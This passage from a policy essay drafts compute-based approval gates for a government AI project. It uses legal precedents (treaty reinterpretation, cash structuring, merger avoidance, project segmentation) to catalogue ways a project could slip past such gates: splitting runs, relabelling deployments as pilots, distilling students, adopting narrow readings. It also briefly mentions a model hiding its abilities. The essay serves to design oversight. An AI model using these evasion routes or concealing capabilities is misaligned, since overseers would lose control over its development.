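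*Too Bad Administration's WPR "Hostilities" Gambit Isn't Working (It Might Have)* (Opinio Juris, 2011) argues that Koh had a good case, which might have persuaded Congress if he had made it sooner. The administration had offered only a couple of sentences on 15 June, so critics had two weeks to mock its reading of "hostilities" before Koh explained it. The reading survived anyway, and the Libya campaign ended in October 2011 without authorisation from Congress.

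### Rules on dangerous pathogens

In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The limit depended on predicting an experiment's result, so someone had to decide which predictions were reasonable.

The best-known dispute concerned EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit that studied bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology on a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In 2016 NIH staff asked whether the pause covered EcoHealth's plan to make hybrid viruses. EcoHealth argued that it didn't, and NIH agreed, on condition that the work stop if a hybrid grew much faster than the original virus. Defenders said nobody had good reason to expect a more dangerous virus. Critics replied that this was "gain-of-function" research in the ordinary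 sense, because the result of mixing viruses was hard to predict. Officials and senators were still arguing about it years later, often using different definitions of the term.

The US government has redefined risky pathogen research several times. New guidance in 2017 covered pathogens with pandemic potential, and a 2024 policy combined it with older rules on research that people could misuse. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a broader definition of dangerous gain-of-function research and a suspension of funding for work that might meet it. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines for new rules had passed without a policy and that NIH still appeared to be funding risky work on viruses.

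The newest policy is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026. It replaces lists of regulated pathogens with a test based on risk. Research is dangerous under the policy if it could seriously harm society and "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or infect new hosts. Federal agencies may not fund dangerous research. They may fund research that could "potentially" lead to one of those outcomes, but only after a review to make sure it doesn't meet the definition of dangerous research.

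The new test can cover any pathogen, including new ones that a list might miss, but it is harder to apply than a list because people can disagree about its terms. The policy says that research "has the potential" for an outcome if experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", but it doesn't define a "substantial risk". A scientist who thinks an experiment has a 5% chance of making a virus more contagious could reasonably put it in either category, and research in only one of those categories can receive funding.

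The scientist applying for the grant makes the first classification, in a signed statement that their institution must certify. The funding agency checks every statement, and a review body with members from outside the project can audit up to 25% of those that report no danger. If the body picks statements at random, a false one has at least a 75% chance of not being audited. Penalties include up to five years without federal life sciences funding, so a deliberate lie would be risky, but an optimistic estimate would be harder to punish.

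The review body is more independent than the scientist's own institution, but the funding agencies set it up and it only makes recommendations. Agencies can ask for a faster review of work they consider "critical to national security". Purely computational research is mostly exempt, even when it designs new biological agents.

Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) had the opposite worry, warning that the restrictions could weaken preparations for future outbreaks. A definition can block useful work as well as miss dangerous work, so changing it isn't always an attempt to escape a limit.

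### What the cases have in common

| | ABM Treaty | Libya | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the reading | State Department's legal adviser | State Department's legal adviser, with the President's backing | Scientists and the agency funding them |
| What outsiders could see | The conclusion, but not the negotiating record | A few sentences, then a full defence | Little about individual decisions at the time |
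| What happened to the text | Unchanged | Unchanged | Replaced several times |
| What ended the reading | Congress blocked the tests, then a new administration dropped it | Nothing | New policies with new definitions |

In each case, the people who wanted to act, or lawyers who worked for the same government, interpreted the limit. The ABM and Libya cases are closest to a redefinition loophole, since the text stayed the same and officials said they were obeying it. In the pathogen case, the government kept replacing an internal policy, which a state AI project might also do. Those changes were public, and some made the rules stricter.

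Three cases can't show how often governments do this. These are famous because the readings became public and people fought over them, so they leave out readings that stayed secret. They also leave out the times when a lawyer said no and the officials gave up, which may be common and would leave few records. All three are American, and other governments have different courts and legislatures. Koplow (1989), in *Constitutional Bait and Switch*, examines four disputes over arms treaties, including the ABM Treaty, but chose them for the same reason. The evidence does show that senior officials in administrations of both parties have openly reinterpreted treaties and statutes that limited them, and that lawyers have defended those readings. It would be unwise to assume that nobody would do the same to a safety gate.

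### Readings that failed

Koplow describes an older case in which senators rejected a narrow reading of a treaty. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. When the Nixon administration asked the Senate to approve it in 1970, officials said it didn't cover tear gas or herbicides, both of which US forces were using in Vietnam. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee and most other countries thought it did, and the committee put off a decision.

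In December 1974 the Ford administration offered a compromise that kept its legal view that the Geneva Protocol did not cover tear gas and herbicides, but promised, as national policy, not to use them first in war except in specified circumstances. This gave up most of what its narrow reading would have allowed. Senators could obtain the promise because the administration still needed their votes to ratify the protocol, which the United States did the next month. Congress would have similar leverage over an AI project before creating it or paying for its data centres. Committees could then ask whether three linked training runs count as one and put the answer on record.

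The Biden Condition, a written rule about changes of treaty interpretation, later influenced a decision inside the government. In 1996 the Clinton administration's lawyers considered a new map for a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. They decided that the map wasn't a formal amendment, which could have been a reason to avoid a vote. But they followed the Condition and decided that the map needed Senate approval because it changed an understanding shared with the Senate.

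### Who may interpret an AI gate

If the sample gate doesn't name anyone to decide whether two linked runs count as one, the only opinion anyone hears may come from the project's lawyers. The board would be a better judge because it has no duty to deliver a model. The project could still argue for its own interpretations.

Congress would also need to know about them in time. The Obama administration explained its reading of "hostilities" 88 days after the strikes began. In that time, the cluster in the earlier examples could perform 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about three quarters of the sample gate's limit. Senators waited about a year for the ABM negotiating record, long enough for the same cluster to finish three runs of 10^27 FLOP.

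The following invented clause would deal with both problems:

> The board decides what this rule covers. Until it does, the project must follow the stricter reading. The project must write down every reading that takes an activity outside the rule, attach any dissent from government lawyers, and send both to the board and the responsible committees of Congress at least 30 days before acting on the reading. If officials told Congress what a term meant when it passed this rule, only Congress may adopt a looser meaning.

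The last sentence adapts the Biden Condition. The duty to attach dissents would have let senators in 2011 hear from the lawyers who disagreed with Koh. Thirty days might be too long in a war, but a large training run takes months to plan, and the project could submit its interpretation while it was still reserving chips. For small questions, the board could publish standing answers so engineers wouldn't have to ask each time.

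Some readings would have to remain classified, especially if they described a weapon or an intelligence target. But most definitions reveal little about how to build a model. For example, the public could know that the project treats linked runs as one without learning where the clusters are or what data they use. When a reading has to stay secret, committee members and their cleared staff should still receive the full text and the reasoning rather than a two-sentence summary.

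The board could borrow Nitze's question about Soviet interceptors and ask whether American officials would accept it if a Chinese project, under an agreement with the same wording, trained a model in three stages and declared three small runs. If they would not, the board should be suspicious of the reading at home. Koplow's tests for treaties are also useful. They include what officials told legislators beforehand, how far the new reading departs from the old one, and whether the change releases the government from an obligation.

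The board could still come under pressure. A President who could dismiss its members might replace them with people who preferred a different interpretation, and might also claim a constitutional right to decide what the law means for the executive branch. Written interpretations would at least let Congress see the change and withhold money in response, as it did with the missile tests.

### Statutes, internal rules and the January 2026 memorandum

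The legal form of the gate also matters, because officials can usually change an internal rule without asking Congress. For example, in a memorandum on AI strategy dated 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth of the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) told the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board". The board has authority to "waive non-statutory requirements" and can pass obstacles up the chain of command for immediate resolution (Department of War, 2026).

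Hegseth lists testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with security authorisations, contracting and hiring rules. He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time for review.

The memorandum mainly concerns the armed forces' use of AI and doesn't mention a gate on training. But if the sample gate were only a department policy, it would be a non-statutory requirement, which the Barrier Removal Board could waive at a monthly meeting. The waiver would be open if the department published the decision, but the memorandum doesn't require the department to publish waivers or report them to Congress.

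The Barrier Removal Board has no authority to waive a statute. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) contrasts the memorandum with the 2026 defence authorisation act, which contains binding requirements on AI cybersecurity and on teams that assess AI models. People could still argue about which requirements are statutory. Suppose Congress required a "safety assessment" and the department's own rules specified 50 hacking tests with ten attempts each. The board might conclude that only the assessment was statutory, waive the tests, and accept a two-page form as the assessment.

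Hegseth also orders the department to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services. A company that supplied a model on those terms might be unable to object if the department ignored an internal gate, because breaking a department policy isn't necessarily unlawful. If the gate were set by statute, violating it would be unlawful, and the company would have grounds to refuse.

The essential parts of an AI gate therefore belong in a statute: the limit, the definition of what counts towards it, the board's authority to interpret it, and the duty to send interpretations to Congress. Lists of tests and other technical details will need frequent changes, so the statute could let the board set them and bar other officials from waiving them. The executive replaced the main definitions in its pathogen policies in 2017, 2024 and 2026, which shows the risk of leaving everything to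 the executive.

A statute could be reinterpreted too, as the War Powers Resolution and the ABM Treaty were, though both were binding law. Congress had more success when it banned specific tests in a bill the President needed. It could do the same here by barring spending on any training that takes a model above 10^27 FLOP, counting every stage, until the board has approved a safety case. The project's lawyers could still argue about what "every stage" means, but the officials who release the money would also have to accept their argument.

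## Rules against avoidance and a redrafted gate

The clauses proposed so far each close a known gap. A project under pressure would look for others, and Congress might need months to respond. Lawyers have faced the same problem with bank deposits, mergers and public works, and some of their legal tools cover arrangements the drafters never imagined.

### Rules and standards

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared two kinds of law in a 1992 article, *Rules Versus Standards*. A rule settles what is allowed before anyone acts, for example by banning driving above 55 miles an hour. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a judge to decide afterwards what was excessive. Rules take more work to write but less to follow and enforce. Kaplow concluded that rules make more sense for conduct that happens often, because writing a rule once saves work in many later cases, and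 that standards make more sense for conduct that is rare or varies a lot.

An AI project needs both case-by-case judgment and clear rules. The cluster in the earlier examples can complete about three runs of 10^27 FLOP a year, few enough for a board to judge each one carefully. It can also run hundreds of jobs of 10^25 FLOP and many thousands of smaller ones, and engineers need to know immediately which of those require a vote.

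Rules are predictable, which also makes them easier to game. A project that knows the limit is 10^27 FLOP can stop at 9.9 × 10^26. A ban on training any "dangerously powerful" model without approval could cover that model and tricks that nobody has invented yet, but its reach would depend on who judged the danger. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the same trade-off in President Biden's executive order. Developers could check for themselves whether they had passed the order's compute threshold. The order's broader definition covered models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", which nobody could measure with the same certainty.

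### Splitting cash deposits

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. To avoid a report, a customer with $27,000 might deposit $9,000 on each of three days. According to the Justice Department's *Structuring*, an archived guide for prosecutors, courts in several regions held that this wasn't a crime, so Congress banned it in 1986. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* (31 USC 5324) makes it illegal to "structure or assist in structuring" a transaction "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements". The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison.

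The ban covers new methods because it doesn't list specific ones. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, guidance from a council of US bank regulators, quotes the official definition, which covers transactions of any amount, at one or more banks, on one or more days, "in any manner". But the customer must have intended to evade the report. According to the guidance, depositing $9,900 on a Monday and again on the Wednesday doesn't prove that intent.

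In *Ratzlaf v. United States*, the Supreme Court (1994) held that to prove a "willful" violation, prosecutors had to show that defendants knew structuring was illegal, as well as that they meant to avoid the bank's report. Prosecutors had to drop many pending cases, and Congress removed the requirement later that year. A similar requirement would ruin an AI gate, since a manager could nearly always produce a lawyer's memo saying the plan was legal.

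Banks also follow a rule that applies whatever the customer's motive. Under eCFR's *Aggregation*, from the government's online code of regulations, several cash transactions "shall be treated as a single transaction" if the bank knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. Three deposits of $9,000 in a day count as $27,000. If the customer spreads them over three days, this rule doesn't apply, and only the ban on structuring does.

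The draft counting rule for training compute is like the mechanical rule but has no one-day limit, because earlier training stays in the weights however long the project waits. Unlike a ban based on purpose, it would cover the team whose budget arrived in three parts and that therefore trained in three stages.

Both rules are still in force. Counsel Stack, a legal database, lists the ban as current through a law from the present Congress, and the aggregation rule was unchanged in August 2026.

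### Disguised mergers

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before large mergers, then wait while officials review the deal. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010), 16 CFR 801.90, covers any device "entered into or employed for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply". Officials must disregard the device and apply the law to "the substance of the transaction".

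*When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), an article by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes how this has worked. In 1987 the construction company Beazer bought $14.8 million of shares in Koppers, just below the $15 million threshold. A partnership that Beazer had formed with two financial institutions bought more, and Beazer later bought out its partners. Beazer paid a $760,000 penalty in 1992.

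Canon's purchase of Toshiba's medical business in 2016 was more elaborate. Toshiba needed the money before its financial year ended on 31 March, which left no time for a review. Canon paid $6.1 billion for options and a single non-voting share. A company created for the deal, with almost nothing to gain or lose from the business, held the voting shares until the review was over. Canon and Toshiba each paid a $2.5 million penalty. The FTC explained that it made no difference whether a device eliminated a filing or only delayed it.

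After the case, FTC staff proposed testing whether the benefit that motivates the structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba's need for money was real, but it got the money early by postponing the review. An AI project that called a deployment a "pilot" to meet an urgent deadline would fail the same test, even if the deadline was real. The team with the three-part budget would pass because its reason for splitting the run was unrelated to the board.

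The regulation has limits. HSF Kramer argues that companies may price a deal just below the threshold, even to avoid filing, because the deal really is below it. The firm also defends a more controversial deal, in which Nvidia paid $20 billion in December 2025 for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, another chip designer, and hired many of its key staff. FTC staff have long held that a non-exclusive licence isn't an asset under the merger rules, and hiring people doesn't require a filing either. Two senators asked whether Nvidia had chosen this structure to avoid scrutiny. HSF Kramer replies that the deal had real economic substance and that Groq stayed in business. The firm isn't neutral, since companies pay law firms for advice on such deals, but the regulation looks weakest where officials have already declared each part of an arrangement exempt.

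The regulation still applies, though HSF Kramer calls its enforcement "sporadic". In November 2025 the FTC used it to warn Novo Nordisk about a planned acquisition, writing that firms "cannot evade HSR review by disaggregating an acquisition into multiple steps". A Texas court struck down the government's new notification form in February 2026, but BakerHostetler's *Federal Court Vacates and Sets Aside the New HSR Form* (2026) notes that the ruling didn't change which deals companies must report.

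### Dividing a government project

Environmental law offers the closest precedent for a state AI project, because it restricts the government's own decisions. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the effects of major actions before taking them. An agency could try to avoid this requirement by approving a long road in short sections, each of which does little harm. Regulations from 1978 barred agencies from avoiding a finding of significance by "terming an action temporary or by breaking it down into small component parts". The same wording would cover an AI project that called its deployments previews, or counted one training run as three, to avoid a safety gate.

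Courts enforced the principle. In *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. FERC* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the energy regulator had wrongly reviewed one pipeline upgrade separately from three others on the same line. The plaintiffs could sue because they knew about the pipeline, but few outsiders would know enough about a classified AI project to bring a case.

The bar on dividing projects is now weaker. In 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the regulations that contained those words, so the bar now rests on the statute, past court decisions and individual agencies' procedures. That May, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court told judges to defer heavily to agencies on how far a review should reach, and held that agencies need not study the effects of separate projects. An agency that describes its projects as separate now has a better chance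 of winning in court. The executive could delete the clearest wording because it was in a regulation, which is another reason to put the AI gate in a statute.

### A trigger on the whole project

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating the developer, which would avoid many disputes about runs and models. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The rules then apply to the developer's work as a whole, whatever it calls its models.

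They list questions that must be settled to count training compute, such as whether repeated work counts twice when a run fails and restarts from an earlier checkpoint. The hardest example involves AI research done by AI. Suppose a large, regulated model discovers a better design, and the developer uses it to train a powerful new model with compute below the limit. The new model has no weights or data from the old one, so even a count based on lineage would not link the two.

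A rule that applies to the whole developer can also cover risks that don't come from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. Each may be fairly safe until the two are used together. They also mention that a foreign government could steal and use a badly guarded algorithm.

They suggest regular reports from developers on any major new capabilities, instead of a definition of a "new model". Between reports, developers would disclose any major decision likely to greatly increase capability or bring a serious risk, whether they called it a release, an update or a new kind of training.

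One objection is that a developer could divide its spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already treat companies under common control as one for some purposes, and that so few firms work at the frontier that such tricks would be obvious. Common control is too broad a test inside a government, because the President controls every agency. A better test would be who funds the work and who it is for.

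They give more weight to the objection that dangerous abilities might spread to developers below the threshold. That matters less for a gate on one project, but the government could start a second, smaller project outside the gate. Pistillo and Villalobos use a price of $100 million for 10^26 FLOP. At that price, a $1 billion threshold corresponds to 10^27 FLOP, the sample gate's limit. If the price halves, a programme could do the same training for $500 million and stay below the threshold.

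The bigger problem is that a trigger tied to the project establishes who must follow the rules, but not when they must get approval. Such a trigger would cover a state AI project from its first day. The project would still need a list of steps that require approval, and compute is one of the few things a board can measure before a step begins.

### Whether to keep a compute limit

Ball had argued against compute limits before the Carnegie paper. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in Ball's newsletter, Hyperdimensional, argues mainly that compute is a cost. Banking law can regulate banks by size because banks generally want to grow. AI developers, however, want to get the same results with less compute, and a legal threshold gives them another reason to do it. Chips also get cheaper, so a fixed limit covers more and more developers. If officials raise the limit to spare small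 companies, those companies can soon match older frontier models without reaching it.

A second essay, Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, reports that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4, which had 1.8 trillion, on key benchmarks 18 months after its release. The smaller models had 225 times fewer parameters, but the reduction in training compute was probably much smaller, since developers often train small models on far more data. Ball also warned that a limit on each data centre would give evaders "precise instructions" for splitting a run. Counting compute across the whole project addresses that problem, but it doesn't account for gains in training efficiency.

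Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* (2024) defends the thresholds as a cheap first filter. Models above the threshold would have to undergo tests for dangerous abilities, and only the results would justify restrictions. Without a filter, regulators would have to test thousands of models that almost certainly pose no danger, and startups couldn't afford the tests. Other possible filters, such as the number of users, often can't be measured until after release. For reasoning models, the article proposes also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or inference, or adding a test of whether a model performs as well as those above the threshold. It admits this is "a bit of a fudge".

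Both sides have a point, but the defence has held up less well. It relied on the observation that the best models had always used the most training compute. Since then, post-training and inference have produced large gains without new base models. The defence also relied on the claim that a company was unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, but a state project wouldn't have to lie if it could redefine the terms.

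But Ball's worry about small companies hardly applies to a government project with its own data centres. A limit that is too low would delay the project but wouldn't put a startup out of business. The sensible course is to keep the compute limit as an early warning and add other triggers that still work when the limit becomes outdated.

A rule with two triggers is easier to avoid if a model must meet both. *Legal Considerations* explains that the May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 covered a model if it used more than 10^26 operations in training *or* could be expected to perform like a 2024 model that did. This version was meant to keep up with more efficient training. The final version required more than 10^26 operations *and* a cost above $100 million, so a developer could escape it by getting below either threshold.

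Suppose three triggers each miss 30% of dangerous models, and their errors are independent. If any one trigger is enough to activate the gate, the gate misses 0.3^3, or 2.7%, of dangerous models. If all three must apply, it misses 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66%. Requiring only one trigger also causes more false alarms. If each has a 10% false alarm rate, about 27% of harmless models would set off at least one. The true benefit would be smaller because real triggers aren't independent. For example, a small distilled model may fall below limits on both compute and cost.

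Limits also need regular revision. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by a threshold measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became useless, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best", according to *Legal Considerations*. Changing a US regulation normally takes between several months and several years, though Congress can shorten the process by statute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds every year, then after three years, matching a model trained with 10^27 FLOP today would take about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

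### The redrafted gate

The following invented text would replace the sample gate. It condenses the clauses from earlier sections and adds the tools described above.

> 1. The project may not take any step in clause 3 until the board has approved a safety case for that step.
> 2. "The project" means everyone who trains, tests or runs models with its money, on its orders or mainly for its use, and any other federal programme that plans to spend more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI. A model's training compute includes every stage of training, by anyone, and the compute behind any earlier weights or teacher models.
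> 3. The project needs approval before:
>    - (a) a model's training compute passes 10^27 FLOP, or a higher total that the board has approved for it;
>    - (b) anyone uses a model above 10^27 FLOP for real work, or lets it change live code, start training runs or reach an outside network;
>    - (c) a model above 10^25 FLOP exceeds the board's limits on compute per task or on compute for AI research, or gets a major new tool;
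>    - (d) anyone does more training on a model, or expands its use, if it has shown a listed capability or if a required test result is missing or unclear;
>    - (e) the project's computing capacity reaches twice the level that the board last approved.
> 4. The board must review the whole project by 1 March each year. If it has not approved a plan for the next 12 months by then, the project may continue approved uses but may not train any model above 10^25 FLOP or expand any use.
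> 5. The only exemptions are for models with less than 10^25 FLOP of training of their own, unless 3(d) applies, and for closed safety tests of trained models by up to 50 named people for up to 60 days, or longer if the board agrees. Only Congress may add an exemption.
> 6. The project must prove that a step needs no approval. If the evidence leaves doubt, the step needs approval.
> 7. The board must disregard any division, label, transfer or timing, whatever the reason for it, if the same work, done as one step by one organisation, would need approval.
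> 8. The board decides what these clauses mean. Until it decides, the project must follow the stricter reading. The board may lower a limit, but only Congress may raise one or loosen a definition.

Clause 3(e) makes total size a trigger. If the board has approved 100,000 chips, the project must return to the board before it reaches the equivalent of 200,000, whether it wants them for training, inference or something with a new name. An auditor can check this by counting chips and reading electricity bills. This check won't detect a project that uses its existing chips much more efficiently.

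That is one reason for the dated review in clause 4, which happens even if no other trigger applies. The board would look at everything the project had learned to do in the past year, including any better design its models had discovered. A missed deadline would hold up the project rather than count as approval, so a President could not help the project by leaving seats on the board empty.

The list of exemptions in clause 5 is closed, so "research", "pilot" and "preview" have no legal effect. A project can still use these words in its plans, but must show that the activity fits one of the listed exemptions.

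The burden of proof in clause 6 also settles disputes about measurement. If a model's true compute could be 30% higher than the project's estimate, the project can't prove that the model is under 10^27 FLOP once the estimate passes about 7.7 × 10^26. If it could be only 10% higher, the estimate can reach about 9.1 × 10^26, so the project has a reason to keep better records. Without this clause, poor records would help the project, because the board would struggle to prove that a model was over the limit.

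Clause 7 adapts the merger rule but drops the question of purpose, so the board doesn't have to determine anyone's intent. Instead, the board considers what would have happened if one organisation had done the work in one step. HSF Kramer lists something similar, but only as one sign of an avoidance device. Unrelated small experiments would still need no approval, because doing them together wouldn't produce any single model above the limit.

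The clause matters most for arrangements that the other clauses don't quite fit. For example, the project's engineers might leave to found a company that borrows money, trains a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP and sells the project a licence. Lawyers could argue that the company used its own money and followed nobody's orders. But if the government had promised beforehand to buy the licence at a price that repaid the loan, the government carried the risk, much as Canon did, and the board should treat the training as the project's own. If the company had trained the model for the open market, the training would fall outside the gate, but the project would still need approval under 3(b) to use the model.

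### The old and new wording compared

The table applies both texts to the manoeuvres from earlier sections, reading the sample gate as narrowly as its words allow.

| Manoeuvre | Sample gate | Redrafted gate | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train one model in three stages of 4 × 10^26 FLOP | No approval | Approval before the total passes 10^27, halfway through stage three | A model that really stops at 9 × 10^26, with good records |
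| Divide the stages among agencies and contractors | No approval | Same as above | Work by a smaller federal programme with no link to the project |
| Pre-train with 9 × 10^26, then add 3 × 10^26 of reinforcement learning | No approval | Approval before the total passes 10^27 | Cheap post-training that adds an ability nobody tests for |
| Train a 3 × 10^26 student on a contractor's 5 × 10^27 teacher | No approval | Approval before training the student | Students with less than 10^25 of their own training |
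| Run a 2 × 10^25 model with 1,000 times the usual inference | No approval | Approval above the board's limits | Gains within those limits |
| Use an approved 2 × 10^27 model internally as a "pilot" | No approval | Approval before real work begins | Ideas that closed testers remember and use later |
| Call an alarming test "exploratory" | No effect | The result counts | A model that hides its ability |
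| Use a better algorithm so that 9 × 10^26 does the work of 3 × 10^27 | No approval | Approval only if a test, another trigger or the annual review applies | Up to a year of unnoticed progress |
| Adopt a narrow reading from the project's own lawyers | Works unless someone objects | No effect until the board agrees | A board that agrees too easily |
| Train in secret | Violation | Violation | Anything inspectors can't find |

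The new text works best against division and relabelling, because it counts things that stay the same whatever people call them. Its main weakness is gains in efficiency. A stricter compute limit would help only until the next improvement, so the board would depend on good tests and on what it learned at the annual review. Neither the new text nor any other wording can deal with a secret run.

Small student models may be the most serious remaining gap. A small student that was dangerous at a single task would be exempt until a test or an incident revealed the ability, and nobody has to test it. The board could require a short automatic test for every student of a teacher above 10^27 FLOP, which would take little compute for models this small.

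### Delay, paperwork and vague terms

If the board took 60 days to decide on a safety case and the cluster stood idle, the project would lose about 5 × 10^26 FLOP of work, half the limit for a single model. It could reduce that loss by using the chips for approved work and by applying while it was still planning the run. Emergencies are harder to handle because the redrafted gate has no exemption for them, and a government under cyberattack might want to use an unapproved model the same day. Congress could let the President sign a waiver for up to 14 days, provided the President reports it to the responsible committees within 48 hours. That would be risky, but it is better to waive the rule openly than to stretch the definition of "testing" to allow the use.

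The gate could also overwhelm the board with trivial requests. If clause 3 produced 100 requests a year and each took two days, the board would spend 200 working days on them and have little time left for the dangerous ones. Bank reports on large cash transactions show how this can happen. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by Congress's auditors, found that banks filed about 167 million reports in ten years and that law enforcement agencies looked at about 5.4% of those in the main database. The $10,000 reporting threshold dates from 1972. If it had risen with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports.

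The threshold remains in place despite years of complaints. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) counted about 21.5 million of these reports in 2025 and said that fear of penalties leads banks into "defensive reporting". The committee has advanced a bill to raise the thresholds and link them to inflation. In July, Roland (2026) wrote in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML, reporting cutoffs* that Treasury officials might act on their own.

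IRS investigators defend the current $10,000 threshold and report a 98% conviction rate in recent cases that used bank reports. But that figure is weak evidence for keeping the threshold, because it covers several kinds of report, including those that banks file when a transaction looks suspicious.

Clause 6 would encourage defensive requests too, since an engineer who is unsure has every reason to ask. The board could reduce the load by approving related steps together and letting a small panel handle minor ones. After each annual review, it could also recommend a higher limit to Congress. In interviews with GAO, some banks said the rules on adding up transactions were unclear, and some police agencies said they had no use for large reports that combined unrelated people. The project's reports should therefore list each model's total separately, so the board can tell which model to worry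 about.

A heavy workload creates pressure for informal exemptions. A tired official might tell engineers that a certain kind of fine-tuning "never needs a vote", and they could keep following that advice after the reason for it had gone. In merger review, FTC staff advised in 2003 that special dividends, one-off payments to shareholders, could never count as an avoidance device. Until the staff withdrew that advice, the avoidance rule didn't apply to these dividends. The AI board should put any general advice in writing, send it to Congress and let it expire after 12 months unless renewed.

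The broad terms in the new text are its weakest point. "Real work", "mainly for its use" and "the same work" require judgement, and a friendly board could interpret them so narrowly that they covered almost nothing. Making every term precise would bring back the gaps that clause 7 is meant to close.

The official text of the merger regulation follows the general rule with worked examples, which suggests a partial remedy. Congress could put numerical examples in the AI statute. One might show that three stages of 4 × 10^26 FLOP on the same weights need approval before the total passes 10^27. Others could describe the contractor's student model and the pilot with 300 staff. A board that wanted to excuse one of these cases would have to contradict the statute openly, though it could still claim that a slightly different case was new.
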